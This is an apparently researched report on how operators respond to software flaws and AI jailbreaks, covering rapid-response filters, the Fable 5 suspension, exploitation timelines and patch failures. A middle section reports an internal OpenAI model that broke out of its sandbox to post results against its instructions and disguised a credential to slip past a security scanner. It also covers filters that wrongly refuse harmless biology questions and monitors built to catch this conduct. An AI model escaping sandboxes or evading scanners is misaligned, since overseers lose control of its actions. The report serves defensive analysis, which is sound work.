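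Talos stopped attacks on all 11 real flaws the team tried. Tests of 320 blocks suggested that it could neutralise 75.1% of potential flaws, and that in 71.3% of those cases users would lose no more than they do with an ordinary workaround. That means about 54% of flaws would have a usable block, roughly twice the share that existing settings cover. Some of the other blocks may crash the program. Huang and colleagues accept that risk because a crash doesn't expose data, but it may be unacceptable to an operator whose service must stay up. They tested conventional server programs, so the percentages could differ for an inference engine.

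The cloud reseller in the earlier hypothetical case patched its engine six days after the first attack. If it could have switched off the affected feature on the day the flaw became public, it could have kept its slow patching schedule without being exposed to that attack.

### Blocking a jailbreak after one example

Developers facing a jailbreak have no faulty function to disable, so the usual interim block is an updated safety filter. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and learn to block each kind from a few examples, instead of trying to build a defence that withstands every attack. People had publicly broken even some of the strongest defences within hours of release.

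The team's benchmark covers six kinds of jailbreak. A defence adapts to a few successful examples of each kind and is then tested on new attempts, some of the same kind and others altered as an attacker might alter a jailbreak that had stopped working. The researchers ran the benchmark on three language models, each behind a filter that screens what users type. For each kind of jailbreak, another model wrote up to 1,000 variations on the observed examples to give the defence more to learn from.

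| Method | How it adapts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained filter | Trains the filter on the attacks and on harmless prompts | Best on familiar and altered attacks |
| Text patterns | A model writes patterns that match the attacks | Strong on familiar attacks, much weaker on altered ones |
| Simple classifier | Learns from numerical summaries of prompts | Much weaker on altered attacks |
| Examples for the filter | Shows the filter the five most similar known attacks | Held up better on altered attacks |
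| Added wording | Attaches protective text to each prompt | Sometimes better on altered attacks than on familiar ones |

After one example of each kind of attack, the retrained filter cut the success rate by an average of 99.6% for familiar attacks and 93.6% for altered ones. Across both sets, about 12% of attacks succeeded when the filter was trained only on the observed examples, compared with 1.3% when it was also trained on the full set of machine-written variations.

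All five methods increased refusals of ordinary questions. Peng and colleagues consider the increase acceptable, and it was smallest for the retrained filter. But they measured it on ChatGPT conversations from which other researchers had removed inappropriate material. A nurse asking about overdoses or a programmer asking about a security bug is more likely to set off a new filter than the people in that sample, so the test probably understates the increase in refusals. The retrained filter had also learned from conversations in the same collection, which may have made its increase look smaller.

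The benchmark counts examples rather than hours, and it assumes that developers can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. Peng and colleagues also say a fast response may be inadequate on its own when a single answer could do great harm. A fast response is better suited to misuse that takes many exchanges, because the developer may be able to intervene before most of the damage is done.

### What broad filters cost users

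Anthropic accepted many wrongful refusals when it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the filters block on purpose, so that someone who gets slightly past the filters reaches only material inside the margin. A less capable model answers the blocked requests.

The filter's margin covered almost every biology question. An independent tester, seconds0, put 120 harmless exam questions to the model, and the launch filter blocked 43 of them, including all 15 in high-school biology. It blocked none in mathematics or philosophy. The test is small and nobody has reviewed it, but the result fits Anthropic's description. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends launching with the broad filter on the grounds that refining it first would have delayed the whole model by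 weeks or months.

The company released the narrower biology filter on 7 August, about two months after launch. Staff rewrote the rules for what the filter should block, asked experts to comment, prepared new training data from the rules and retrained the filter. In the company's tests, the new filter sent about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model. It still blocked professional work in areas such as virology and drug development.

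Cybersecurity filters followed a similar course. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer wrongful blocks in the next version. Part of that reduction came from a policy change that let people use the model to find software flaws, so the figure overstates how much more accurate the filter became.

Users also need to know when a block affects them. Anthropic at first hid its restrictions on using Fable 5 to develop advanced AI models. It estimated that the restrictions would affect 0.03% of traffic, but later made them visible and apologised, according to Fortune (2026). A person who gets a poor answer because of a hidden block can't tell whether to rephrase the question, try another model or report a fault.

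Suppose a jailbreak produces 50 dangerous answers a day on a service that handles 10 million requests. A broad new filter would stop 47 of them but wrongly refuse 1 harmless request in 1,000, or about 10,000 a day. The operator should use the filter if a dangerous answer does more than 213 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. That threshold is easy to meet if the jailbreak helps people make weapons and hard to meet if it makes the chatbot swear. If a fallback model reduces the harm of each wrongful refusal to a tenth, the threshold falls to 21 times.

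### Attacks that get past the block, and blocks that stay

A filter trained on known attacks can miss altered versions of them, as happened in Peng and colleagues' tests. An attacker who can try hundreds of times may need to succeed only once, and one who learns how the filter adapts could design attacks to get past it.

Switching off a feature is safer than blocking a known attack because it stops every attack that needs the feature, including those nobody has seen. If a jailbreak gets a model to misuse its email tool, removing the tool prevents the misuse however the attacker words the request. But it also inconveniences everyone who uses the tool honestly, so the choice depends on how bad a missed attack would be.

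Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much more a jailbreak lets someone do than existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort an attack requires and how easily people can find the technique. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. The scale would give operators a better basis than CISA's criteria for deciding how urgently to act.

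Temporary blocks can also outlast the emergency. Once the danger seems to have passed, managers may move engineers to other work and leave the flaw unrepaired, so a new attack or an accidental settings change could expose it. To address this, Goldman recommends continuing to track time to patch alongside time to risk reduction. An operator could also give each block an expiry date, so that someone has to justify renewing it.

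There may never be a complete repair for a jailbreak. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune. If so, the filter is a permanent part of the defence. A deadline is still useful for reducing wrongful refusals, which the company did for biology in August.

### When to stop the service

Beattie and colleagues' model leaves out the option of switching the system off. That option makes sense when

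expected harm avoided > value of the service lost + users' cost of switching

Harm that people could just as easily do with another service doesn't count as avoided. The value of the service includes what it is worth to customers, which may be much more than the operator's revenue. The burden of switching includes moving to another product and checking that it does the same job.

Suppose a flaw in one model creates a 5% chance each day of an incident that would cost 1,000,000, and a repair will take three days. The service is worth 30,000 a day, and users would spend 40,000 on switching if it stopped. Blocking the attack would prevent nine in ten incidents but disable a feature worth 3,000 a day. A fallback model without the flaw would provide two-thirds of the service's usual value, and nobody would need to switch.

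| Choice | Expected loss from an incident | Lost service and switching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 142,600 | 0 | 142,600 |
| Interim block | 14,900 | 9,000 | 23,900 |
| Fallback model | 0 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Stop the service | 0 | 130,000 | 130,000 |

Stopping the service is slightly better than running unprotected, but only because the daily risk is above about 4.5%. Blocking the attack is the cheapest option if the block prevents at least 86% of incidents. If it prevents none, the expected cost is 151,600, which is more than the cost of doing nothing. An operator with an untested block and a working fallback should therefore use the fallback until it has tested the block.

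### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only a few partners could use. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department sent the order and that the government cited national security. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality at login, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

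Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the flaws as minor and already known. The company complied with the directive but objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak. It said that developers would have to stop releasing new models if the government applied that standard to everyone.

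Anthropic then trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, examined the old and new safeguards. The department lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). The new filter probably explains the reversal, but Lutnick did not say which evidence had persuaded the government.

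If Anthropic's tests are right, the suspension prevented little harm. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and every model the company tried could write the same demonstration. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have used one of those. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in this finding, and officials could not have checked it within hours. They knew that one bypass worked and had reason to worry about what else it might unlock. Those reasons better support stopping the service for a few days while experts investigated than stopping it for 18 days.

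The form of the order also made it more disruptive. Because Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality, Americans lost access too. Sending all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 from the first evening would have reduced the risk and left most other uses unaffected, but the order did not allow for that. Critics quoted by NDTV Profit said the shutdown gave Chinese developers of open models time to catch up.

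### OpenAI's pause of an internal model

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused a model used only by its own staff. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company had built the model to work alone for very long periods. In one test, staff told it to post its results only on Slack, the messaging service, but the task's public instructions were to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it from reaching outside systems, and then posted the results on GitHub. In another case it disguised a login credential to get it past a security scanner. Earlier models had usually given up at such barriers, and the tests before deployment had not revealed this persistence.

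OpenAI's existing controls checked each action separately, so a series of acceptable steps could add up to something the company would never have approved. During the pause, its engineers built a monitor that checks the whole sequence. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The engineers also turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks.

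Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. One of the missed actions was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on its machine if it had not timed out. A stricter judge might have rated that as more serious. OpenAI reports no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after access returned, but it does not say how long the pause lasted or what the monitor's error rate was.

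This stop was much easier to justify than the one imposed on Fable 5. The model had few users, all of them employees who could do other work or use other models. The faults also came from the model itself, so stopping it prevented harm that competitors' products would not have caused instead. The new monitor does interrupt staff, though less often since OpenAI adjusted the first version, which was deliberately cautious.

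### Fallback models and shutdown plans

A fallback model is only useful if the operator has it ready, with enough hardware to take the extra traffic. OpenAI could undo its sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025 because it still had the previous weights. The fallback must also be free of the flaw. A second model on the same inference engine doesn't help if the bug is in the engine, and an older model may have weaker safeguards. Scott's *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?* describes one such model, Claude Opus 4.6, as still in service even though it readily produces explicit content that Anthropic's rules forbid.

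In August 2026 Guidelight AI Standards, a non-profit founded by two former OpenAI employees, graded five developers on how well they had prepared for a model that escapes control. It examined public documents on six practices, including monitoring, outside review and containment. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google a D+, xAI a D− and Meta an F, according to La Nación's *De OpenAI a Meta*.

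Guidelight also looked for a containment plan, which a company prepares in advance and starts when it detects a model trying to evade control. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the definition, the plan should state which permissions the company will revoke, who may keep working with the model and when to shut it down completely. OpenAI scored highest on this measure, with three out of five according to Scott. Anthropic and Meta scored lowest, even though Anthropic shared the best overall grade.

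A low score may mean that a company has no plan or that it hasn't published one. Google said the grading did not reflect all its safety measures, and Meta wouldn't say whether it had an internal plan. OpenAI said it had already used its procedure for restricting permissions, pausing work and switching a model off. Lily Li, a lawyer who specialises in AI, said companies have a legal reason to stay vague, because breaking a specific public promise could expose them to a lawsuit for misleading advertising. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from January 2027. A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require them to maintain a technical way to shut their systems down in an emergency.

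Whether the plan works in the middle of the night matters more than whether it is published. Goldman's advice on interim blocks applies here too, since someone needs the authority to act before anyone knows the full extent of the problem. For a public service, the plan should also specify the fallback and the evidence that would allow a restart. Fable 5's users waited 18 days partly because Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Steven Adler, one of Guidelight's founders, accepts that more active defences cost more and create more friction.

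### Delaying a model before release

Delaying an unreleased model is a different decision from stopping a live service. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay its newest model by six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei thought the filters against misuse were not yet good enough for such a capable model. The company also limited its employees' use of the model, and Amodei said the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

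When a developer delays a new model, existing models keep running, so no customer has to rebuild a product or find another supplier. People mainly lose the benefit they would have had from the new model. A developer can therefore justify a delay on weaker evidence of danger than it would need to withdraw a service. Anthropic could also have released the model on time with very broad filters and narrowed them later, an approach it had chosen for Fable 5 in June. That works only if the filters reliably catch dangerous requests.

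AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* raises a different objection. While the public waits, the developer may use the stronger model internally to build an even more capable successor, and outsiders have less chance to understand what is coming. The essay concedes that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but tentatively recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows internal use and development. Anthropic's plan partly meets that condition. It restricts staff use, and the company will experiment with waiting two weeks before using a frontier model to train later ones, but neither measure stops work on the next model.

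## How soon known flaws are exploited

Testing an update, staging it or holding it until night takes hours or days. Whether an operator can safely wait that long depends on how soon attackers use the flaw. The most widely cited figure is the mean time to exploit calculated by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. For flaws disclosed in 2018 and 2019, the first known attack came an average of 63 days after the patch, according to Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws*. The average fell to 44 days for 2020 and early 2021, then to 32 days for 2021 and 2022. It was five days for 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 for 2025, meaning that the first known attack came before the patch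 on average.

A mean of −7 days means that attackers began, on average, a week before the patch came out. A reader who misses the minus sign could think operators have most of a week to act. CISO Community's *The striking collapse of the handoff window* (2026) mistakenly calls the figure a median. A median of −7 would mean that attacks on half of the flaws began at least a week before the patch. A few attacks that began months before the patch can bring a mean down to −7.

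### What a negative average means

To calculate its average time to exploitation for 2023, Mandiant started with 138 flaws disclosed that year that attackers were known to have used. For each flaw, it used the date of the first reported attack, and if a report gave only a month or a quarter, it assumed the latest plausible date. Some earlier attacks probably went unnoticed too, so the true times are almost certainly shorter.

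Of the 138 flaws, 97 were zero-days. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* reports how soon attackers used the other 41: 12% within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. In numbers of flaws, that comes to roughly the following:

| First known attack | Flaws | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 97 | 70% |
| Within a day after it | 5 | 4% |
| After a day but within a week | 7 | 5% |
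| After a week but within a month | 11 | 8% |
| Later | 18 | 13% |

Faster patching could not have prevented the first attacks on those 97 flaws. Of the other 41, an operator that always patched within a day would have fixed about 36 before the first known attack. An operator that took a week would have fixed 29 in time, and one that took a month, 18.

The average can also fall because zero-days make up more of the sample, even if attackers are no quicker to use patched flaws. Zero-days made up 61–62% of Mandiant's sample in earlier years and 70% in 2023. Suppose that attacks on zero-days always began 20 days before the patch and attacks on other flaws 30 days after it. Raising the share of zero-days from 62% to 70% would then move the average from −1 to −5 days, but operators would still have 30 days to install a new patch. Attackers did also get faster with patched flaws. In earlier years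 at least a quarter of these flaws went more than six months without a known attack, but in 2023 only two of the 41 did.

The reason the average kept falling after 2023 is less clear. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, so a surge in zero-days can't explain the fall. Attackers may have started earlier, or investigators may have become better at tracing the first attack. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reported an average of −7 without giving a sample size or a separate figure for patched flaws, which would be the most useful figure for an operator who already has a patch.

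### Why a patch still helps after a zero-day

Time to exploit is measured up to the first known attack on anyone, and most operators are not the first victim. In 2025 at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server software before there was a patch, and three more did so after patches came out in late July. An organisation that had not been attacked before then could still protect itself from the later groups by patching promptly.

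A security advisory quoted in Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023’s Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024) found that attackers have the most success with a flaw within two years of its disclosure, and less as more systems are patched or replaced. But the first days matter more than they used to. Charrier and colleagues see a shrinking gap between a flaw's disclosure and its widespread use by several groups, partly because Chinese espionage groups seem to share exploits.

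An operator that patches a zero-day on the day the fix is released may still be too late. Attackers were exploiting a flaw in Oracle's business software by 9 August 2025, weeks before a patch existed, and many victims learned of the attacks only when extortion emails arrived in late September. This is why CISA pairs some of its shortest patching deadlines with a search for intruders.

### How many flaws attackers ever use

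Mandiant's average excludes flaws that attackers never used, which are the great majority of flaws. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) counts 146 newly disclosed flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, all with severity scores of at least seven out of ten. That was 0.8% of disclosures, up from less than 0.1% in 2022.

The 0.8% is probably too low. Rapid7, which sells security software, counted only seven exploited flaws for 2022, whereas Mandiant found 246 for 2021 and 2022 together. Mandiant's count isn't limited to severe flaws, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Some flaws disclosed in 2025 will also be exploited later. Even if the true share is several times higher, attackers ignore most of the severe flaws.

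Publishing a working exploit doesn't guarantee attacks. Of the flaws from 2023 with public exploit code, 72% had no known attacks, according to Help Net Security. Mandiant puts more weight on how hard the attack is and how much the attacker stands to gain. A flaw in a payments plug-in for the website software WordPress was easy to exploit, and automated attacks began soon after exploit code appeared. Attackers took much longer to exploit a flaw in Fortinet's remote-access software, despite immediate publicity and public exploits, because they first had to get past several other protections.

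The cheapest day to patch depends heavily on the share of flaws that attackers use. Suppose that once attackers start using a flaw, they break into 10% of exposed, unpatched systems within 30 days. The exploitation rate is then about 0.35% a day, five times the 0.07% above which patching at once was cheapest in the earlier example. But a severe flaw about which nothing else is known has a 0.8% chance of ever being used, which lowers the expected rate to about 0.003% a day. With the same costs, the cheapest time to patch is then day 83, or day 37 if the true share of flaws used is 5%.

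An operator that waits that long has to watch for news of attacks. Once it learns that attackers are using the flaw, the 0.35% figure applies and the operator should patch immediately.

### Exploits written in under an hour

Mandiant's figures all predate 2026, and the company did not consider AI a direct cause of breaches in 2025. Two demonstrations in 2026 suggest that attackers could soon move faster. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, compared the code of React, a widely used framework for building websites, before and after several security patches. With help from a language model, he built a working exploit in 30 minutes, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Such work used to take experienced engineers days.

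The other is Goldman's 51-minute attack on Drupal. He estimates in his SC Media column that an expert without AI would have needed at least a couple of days. But the 51 minutes don't include his team's preparation, which began when Drupal announced in advance that a critical patch was coming. The AI assistant also got stuck at one point, and a researcher had to step in.

Both researchers chose their own target and attacked software they controlled. A criminal also has to find vulnerable systems, get past each victim's other defences and profit from the attack. The two results show that operators can no longer count on attackers needing days to write an exploit, but they don't show how often AI can write one this quickly, because people are more likely to publish a success in 30 minutes than a failure after three days.

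Recent attacks on Linux, the operating system on most servers, were slower than the demonstrations but still fast. In late April 2026, a research team published a flaw called Copy Fail, which it had found with a one-hour AI scan. Within days, Iranian attackers were using it to hijack servers. A week later, details of a related flaw, Dirty Frag, became public before any version of Linux had a patch, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours. The Decoder doesn't report whether the attackers used AI to write their exploits.

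### How long defenders take

Defenders are much slower than attackers. The American telecoms company Verizon found in its yearly study of breaches that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw in the KEV catalog, up from 32 a year earlier. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the study covers 13,000 organisations and incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. The organisations fully fixed only 26% of the KEV flaws, down from 38% the year before. They partly fixed another 58% and left 16% untouched, according to Blizine (2026).

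The 43-day median probably covers only the repairs that organisations finished. If they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws, the median delay across all the flaws must be longer than 43 days.

Moody's, the credit-rating company, reports a median time to patch of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to have used and 107 days for others. Its data date from February 2026 and cover flaws disclosed over the previous two years (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). Qualys, a security company that supplies data to Verizon, reports a median of only nine days, using more than a billion repair records collected over four years (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). Much of the difference comes from what each source counts and the date from which it measures.

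| Data | What is repaired | Clock starts at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualys | A KEV flaw on one machine | Detection | Median of 9 days |
| Qualys | A KEV flaw on one machine | KEV listing | 35% still open after 28 days |
| Verizon | A KEV flaw across an organisation | Detection | Median of 43 days |
| Moody's | A flaw known to have been exploited | Disclosure | Median of 87 days |

A company with a flaw on 1,000 machines may repair 900 of them within nine days and the last one after 43. Both numbers are correct, but an attacker needs only one machine that still has the flaw. Moody's counts from disclosure, so its median also includes the time before a company discovers that it has the flaw.

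Staff at these organisations were working as fast as before, with Qualys's median steady at nine days, but the number of cases rose by 78% in a year, to 527 million. Abbasi concludes that human teams have reached a limit and only automation can close the gap. Qualys sells automated patching, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the growing workload is a problem for any team that checks each patch by hand.

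Even the 43 days looks slow, because attackers had started exploiting more than half of the patched flaws in Mandiant's sample within a month. A hosted AI provider that controls all its own servers can patch much faster than the typical organisation.

### Why slow installation matters most

AI could speed up the writing of patches as well as exploits, but that would help less than one might expect. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, modelled the race between the two sides. On any given day after a flaw's disclosure,

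exploitable share = share of systems still unpatched × chance that an exploit exists

The model uses earlier studies' estimates of the speed of each stage, and covers only flaws that become public before there is a patch, which are 22% of all flaws. Developers write about half of the patches for these flaws within ten days and a few much later. Once a patch exists, half of the affected systems install it within about 100 days. The chance that someone has written an exploit rises quickly at first, then more slowly.

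With these settings, the exploitable share peaks at 41% on day 55, and 8.5% of systems are still exploitable after a year. Running the same formula with one stage speeded up shows which delay matters more:

| Change | Peak exploitable share | Share after a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% on day 55 | 8.5% |
| Developers write every patch instantly | 36% on day 45 | 6% |
| Operators install patches five times as fast | 28% on day 19 | Under 1% |

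Most of the exposure occurs while a finished patch waits to be installed. Installing patches faster shortens that wait, whereas writing them instantly would only remove a delay that is usually short.

If AI could write exploits instantly, every unpatched system would be exploitable from the first day. In the model, the exploitable share on day 55 would then be 78%, up from 41% with today's slower exploits. If operators also installed patches five times as fast, the share would be 37%. But faster patching wouldn't help in the first days, when almost no one has the patch.

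Lohn and Jackson don't offer these numbers as precise forecasts. Attackers ignore most flaws, so far fewer than 41% of systems would be broken into, even if that many could be. The model also treats the speed of patching and the speed of writing exploits as independent, but operators may hurry when they hear about an exploit, and attackers may write exploits first for the systems that are slowest to patch. The installation speed came from a 2015 study and may be out of date, though the medians from Verizon and Moody's suggest that installation is still slow.

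### Exploitation times for AI software

None of these averages is specific to AI software. Mandiant's figures combine firewalls, phones, browsers and business software, so they can't show whether attackers exploit flaws in inference engines and agent software faster or slower than flaws in other products. Answering that would require a record of every flaw disclosed in the main inference engines and agent tools, including those nobody attacked, with the dates of the patch, the disclosure and the first known attack.

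Attackers might exploit flaws in AI servers faster or more slowly than flaws in other systems. Many inference engines are open source, so an attacker can compare the code before and after a patch, as Anand did with React. Servers full of GPUs and valuable weights are also attractive targets. But an engine that only the company's own application can reach may be harder to attack than an internet-facing firewall. Late detection could also make attacks on AI servers look rarer and slower than they are. Charrier and colleagues suspect this happens with network devices, which often can't run standard monitoring software.

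A short record without attacks would be weak evidence that attacks are rare. Even if none of 30 flaws in an engine had a known attack, the true share of flaws that attackers use could still be as high as 10%.

Researchers could get an answer faster with decoys like the Honeynet Project's. They would put vulnerable copies of an inference engine on the internet on the day a patch came out and record when attackers broke into each one. To show with 95% confidence that the exploitation rate is below the threshold of 0.07% a day, they would need about 4,300 server-days without a break-in, or 143 decoys for 30 days. This assumes that attacks on the decoys are independent. If one automated scan can find and break into all of them, 143 identical decoys provide much less evidence than 143 independent ones would. Decoys also can't measure attacks by groups that choose their victims carefully.

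### How soon people reuse jailbreaks

Jailbreaks may spread faster than software exploits, because people can reuse a jailbreak someone has posted without studying a patch or writing code. But evidence about how soon people find jailbreaks is easier to get than evidence about how soon others reuse them. For example, researchers found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its launch, but that doesn't show how soon anyone would have used it to do harm.

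The developer of a hosted model has most of the data needed to measure how soon people exploit a known jailbreak. After someone publishes a jailbreak or reports one privately, the developer can search its logs for the first use by another account, then count how many accounts use it each hour and how many get a dangerous answer. It would have to decide how much rewording makes a jailbreak a new one. It should also include the jailbreaks that nobody reused, because otherwise its average, like Mandiant's, would cover only the flaws that were exploited.

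Results for privately reported jailbreaks would be especially useful. If other people rarely used a jailbreak in the week after it was reported, the developer could spend that week testing a filter. If they were usually using it within an hour, the developer would need to add a temporary block first and test the lasting fix afterwards. Developers can't use logs to measure this for downloaded models, because they don't see the conversations.

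## How often urgent updates do harm

The calculations so far assume that 18% of security patches are faulty, because vendors revised or withdrew that share of the patches in the 2002 data. If the true figure is much lower today, operators have less reason to wait. Recent studies give figures from under 1% to 20%, but they count different things.

### Patch failures since 2002

The largest count, in Qi, Li and Wang's *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026), covers 25,113 flaws in open-source software with a patch on record in the National Vulnerability Database. The database listed more than one patch for 1,646 of them, and the researchers reviewed all of those by hand to find out why. About half the time, developers had only made the same repair in several versions or projects. But the first patch was incomplete in 641 cases (2.6% of all the flaws) and introduced a new bug in 119 (0.5%).

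Both shares are probably too low. Qi and colleagues could count a second patch only if someone had added it to the flaw's entry. When attackers find a way round a patch, the database may list that as a new flaw, so it shows two flaws with one successful patch each. This happened with Microsoft's SharePoint in 2025.

The highest figure comes from the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws from researchers. Its communications manager, Dustin Childs, told Hurley (2022) that 10–20% of the bugs it bought resulted from faulty or incomplete patches. This is a share of bugs, so it doesn't measure how often patches fail. If vendors issued 1,000 patches, 20 of them faulty, and the initiative bought 100 bugs, including one from each faulty patch, the figure would be 20% even though only 2% of the patches had failed. Researchers also have good reason to look for bugs in recently patched code,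 since they can see from the patch where the weak spot was.

Childs thought patches were getting worse because companies preferred to put their engineers on the next version. His organisation responded by giving vendors less time to fix bugs left by incomplete patches. *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches* (Gorenc, 2022) set a limit of 30 days, instead of the usual 120, for most critical cases where attacks were under way or likely. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, patches may be improving, however. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) reports a gradual decline in incomplete security fixes, but the study found only 26, too few to settle the matter.

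If someone has published a working exploit, an operator can run it against the patched version instead of relying on averages. In *x.js*, Afonso, Pereira and colleagues (2026) ran exploits for flaws in JavaScript packages against the supposedly repaired versions. They found two packages whose latest releases were still exploitable, although the official advisories listed them as patched. Passing such a test shows only that the patch stops that one attack.

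### Why an incomplete patch is a poor reason to wait

A patch that introduces a bug can take down a working system, so an operator gains by waiting for others to find the bug first. An incomplete patch leaves the system open to some attacks, but an unpatched system is open to them too. Only the risk of new bugs is a reason to delay, and in Qi and colleagues' data that risk is much smaller than the risk of an incomplete patch.

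Using 0.5% instead of 18% in the earlier example lowers the exploitation rate above which patching at once costs least from 0.07% a day to about 0.002%. A severe flaw about which nothing else is known had an expected rate of about 0.003%, so the operator should now patch it immediately instead of on day 83. But this result is sensitive to the share of patches that introduce a bug. If the share is 1.5%, patching such a flaw costs least almost three weeks after release.

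An incomplete patch can do harm if it leads people to think the danger is over. An operator that removes its interim block as soon as the patch is installed may be more exposed than before, so it should test the patch against variations of the attack before lifting the block.

In the SharePoint case, delaying the update would have helped little. In May 2025, contestants at a hacking competition combined two flaws to take control of a SharePoint server without logging in, according to Rapid7 (2025). Microsoft released patches on 8 July, and attacks began on 17 July. The security company Kaspersky then showed that one of the patches was trivially easy to bypass, as heise online's *Gaps in Microsoft SharePoint* reports. Microsoft concedes in *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) that the July update only "partially addressed" the flaws. It began releasing better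 patches on 20 July and covered the last supported version on 21 July. Attackers had compromised at least 85 servers by then, according to Computing's *Microsoft issues emergency patches for SharePoint zero-day vulnerabilities*.

A staged rollout would not have caught this fault, because the patched servers worked normally. Microsoft could have caught it by trying variations of the original attack before release. Customers who had skipped the first patch had one fewer update to install, since the later updates included the earlier ones, but in the meantime they were exposed to both the original attack and the new one.

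Nobody has established whether attackers broke into servers that had the first patch. If they did, even customers who had installed it on time had to search for intruders. Microsoft also told all customers to replace the cryptographic keys on their servers, because an attacker who had stolen the old keys could get back in after the repair.

Microsoft had almost two months to prepare the patch that failed, so haste doesn't explain the failure. The emergency replacements took days and, according to heise online, closed all the known holes, though by then the engineers had learned from the attacks what they had missed.

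### Changes that crashed systems

Companies publish detailed post-mortems mainly when an update has gone badly wrong, so these accounts can't show how often updates fail. They are better evidence of how long faults last and why tests miss them.

| Faulty change | Operator noticed after | Operator stopped it after | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | 3 minutes | 25 minutes | 28% of its web traffic |
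| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | 78 minutes at most | 78 minutes | Over 8 million computers |
| Grok, 7 July 2025 | By the next morning | 16 hours | Not published |
| GPT-4o, 24 April 2025 | 3 days | About 5 days | Not published |
| Claude routing fault, 5 August 2025 | About 3 weeks | 30 days | Up to 16% of requests to one model |

The Cloudflare and CrowdStrike faults stopped systems from working, which engineers and customers notice within minutes. In the other three cases, the service kept running but gave bad answers.

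CrowdStrike's security software runs on its customers' computers and regularly receives files that define the suspicious activity it should detect. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC on a Friday and withdrew it at 05:27. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the file required the software to check a 21st piece of data, but the software supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing one. Earlier tests and releases had accepted any value in the 21st position, so the software had never had to read it.

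A faulty CrowdStrike update made more than eight million Windows systems restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Withdrawing the update prevented further crashes but didn't fix the machines already affected. About 99% of the usual number of systems were online by 29 July, ten days after the crashes began. An operator that estimates the harm from a faulty update by how long a rollback takes could therefore underestimate it by a factor of more than a hundred.

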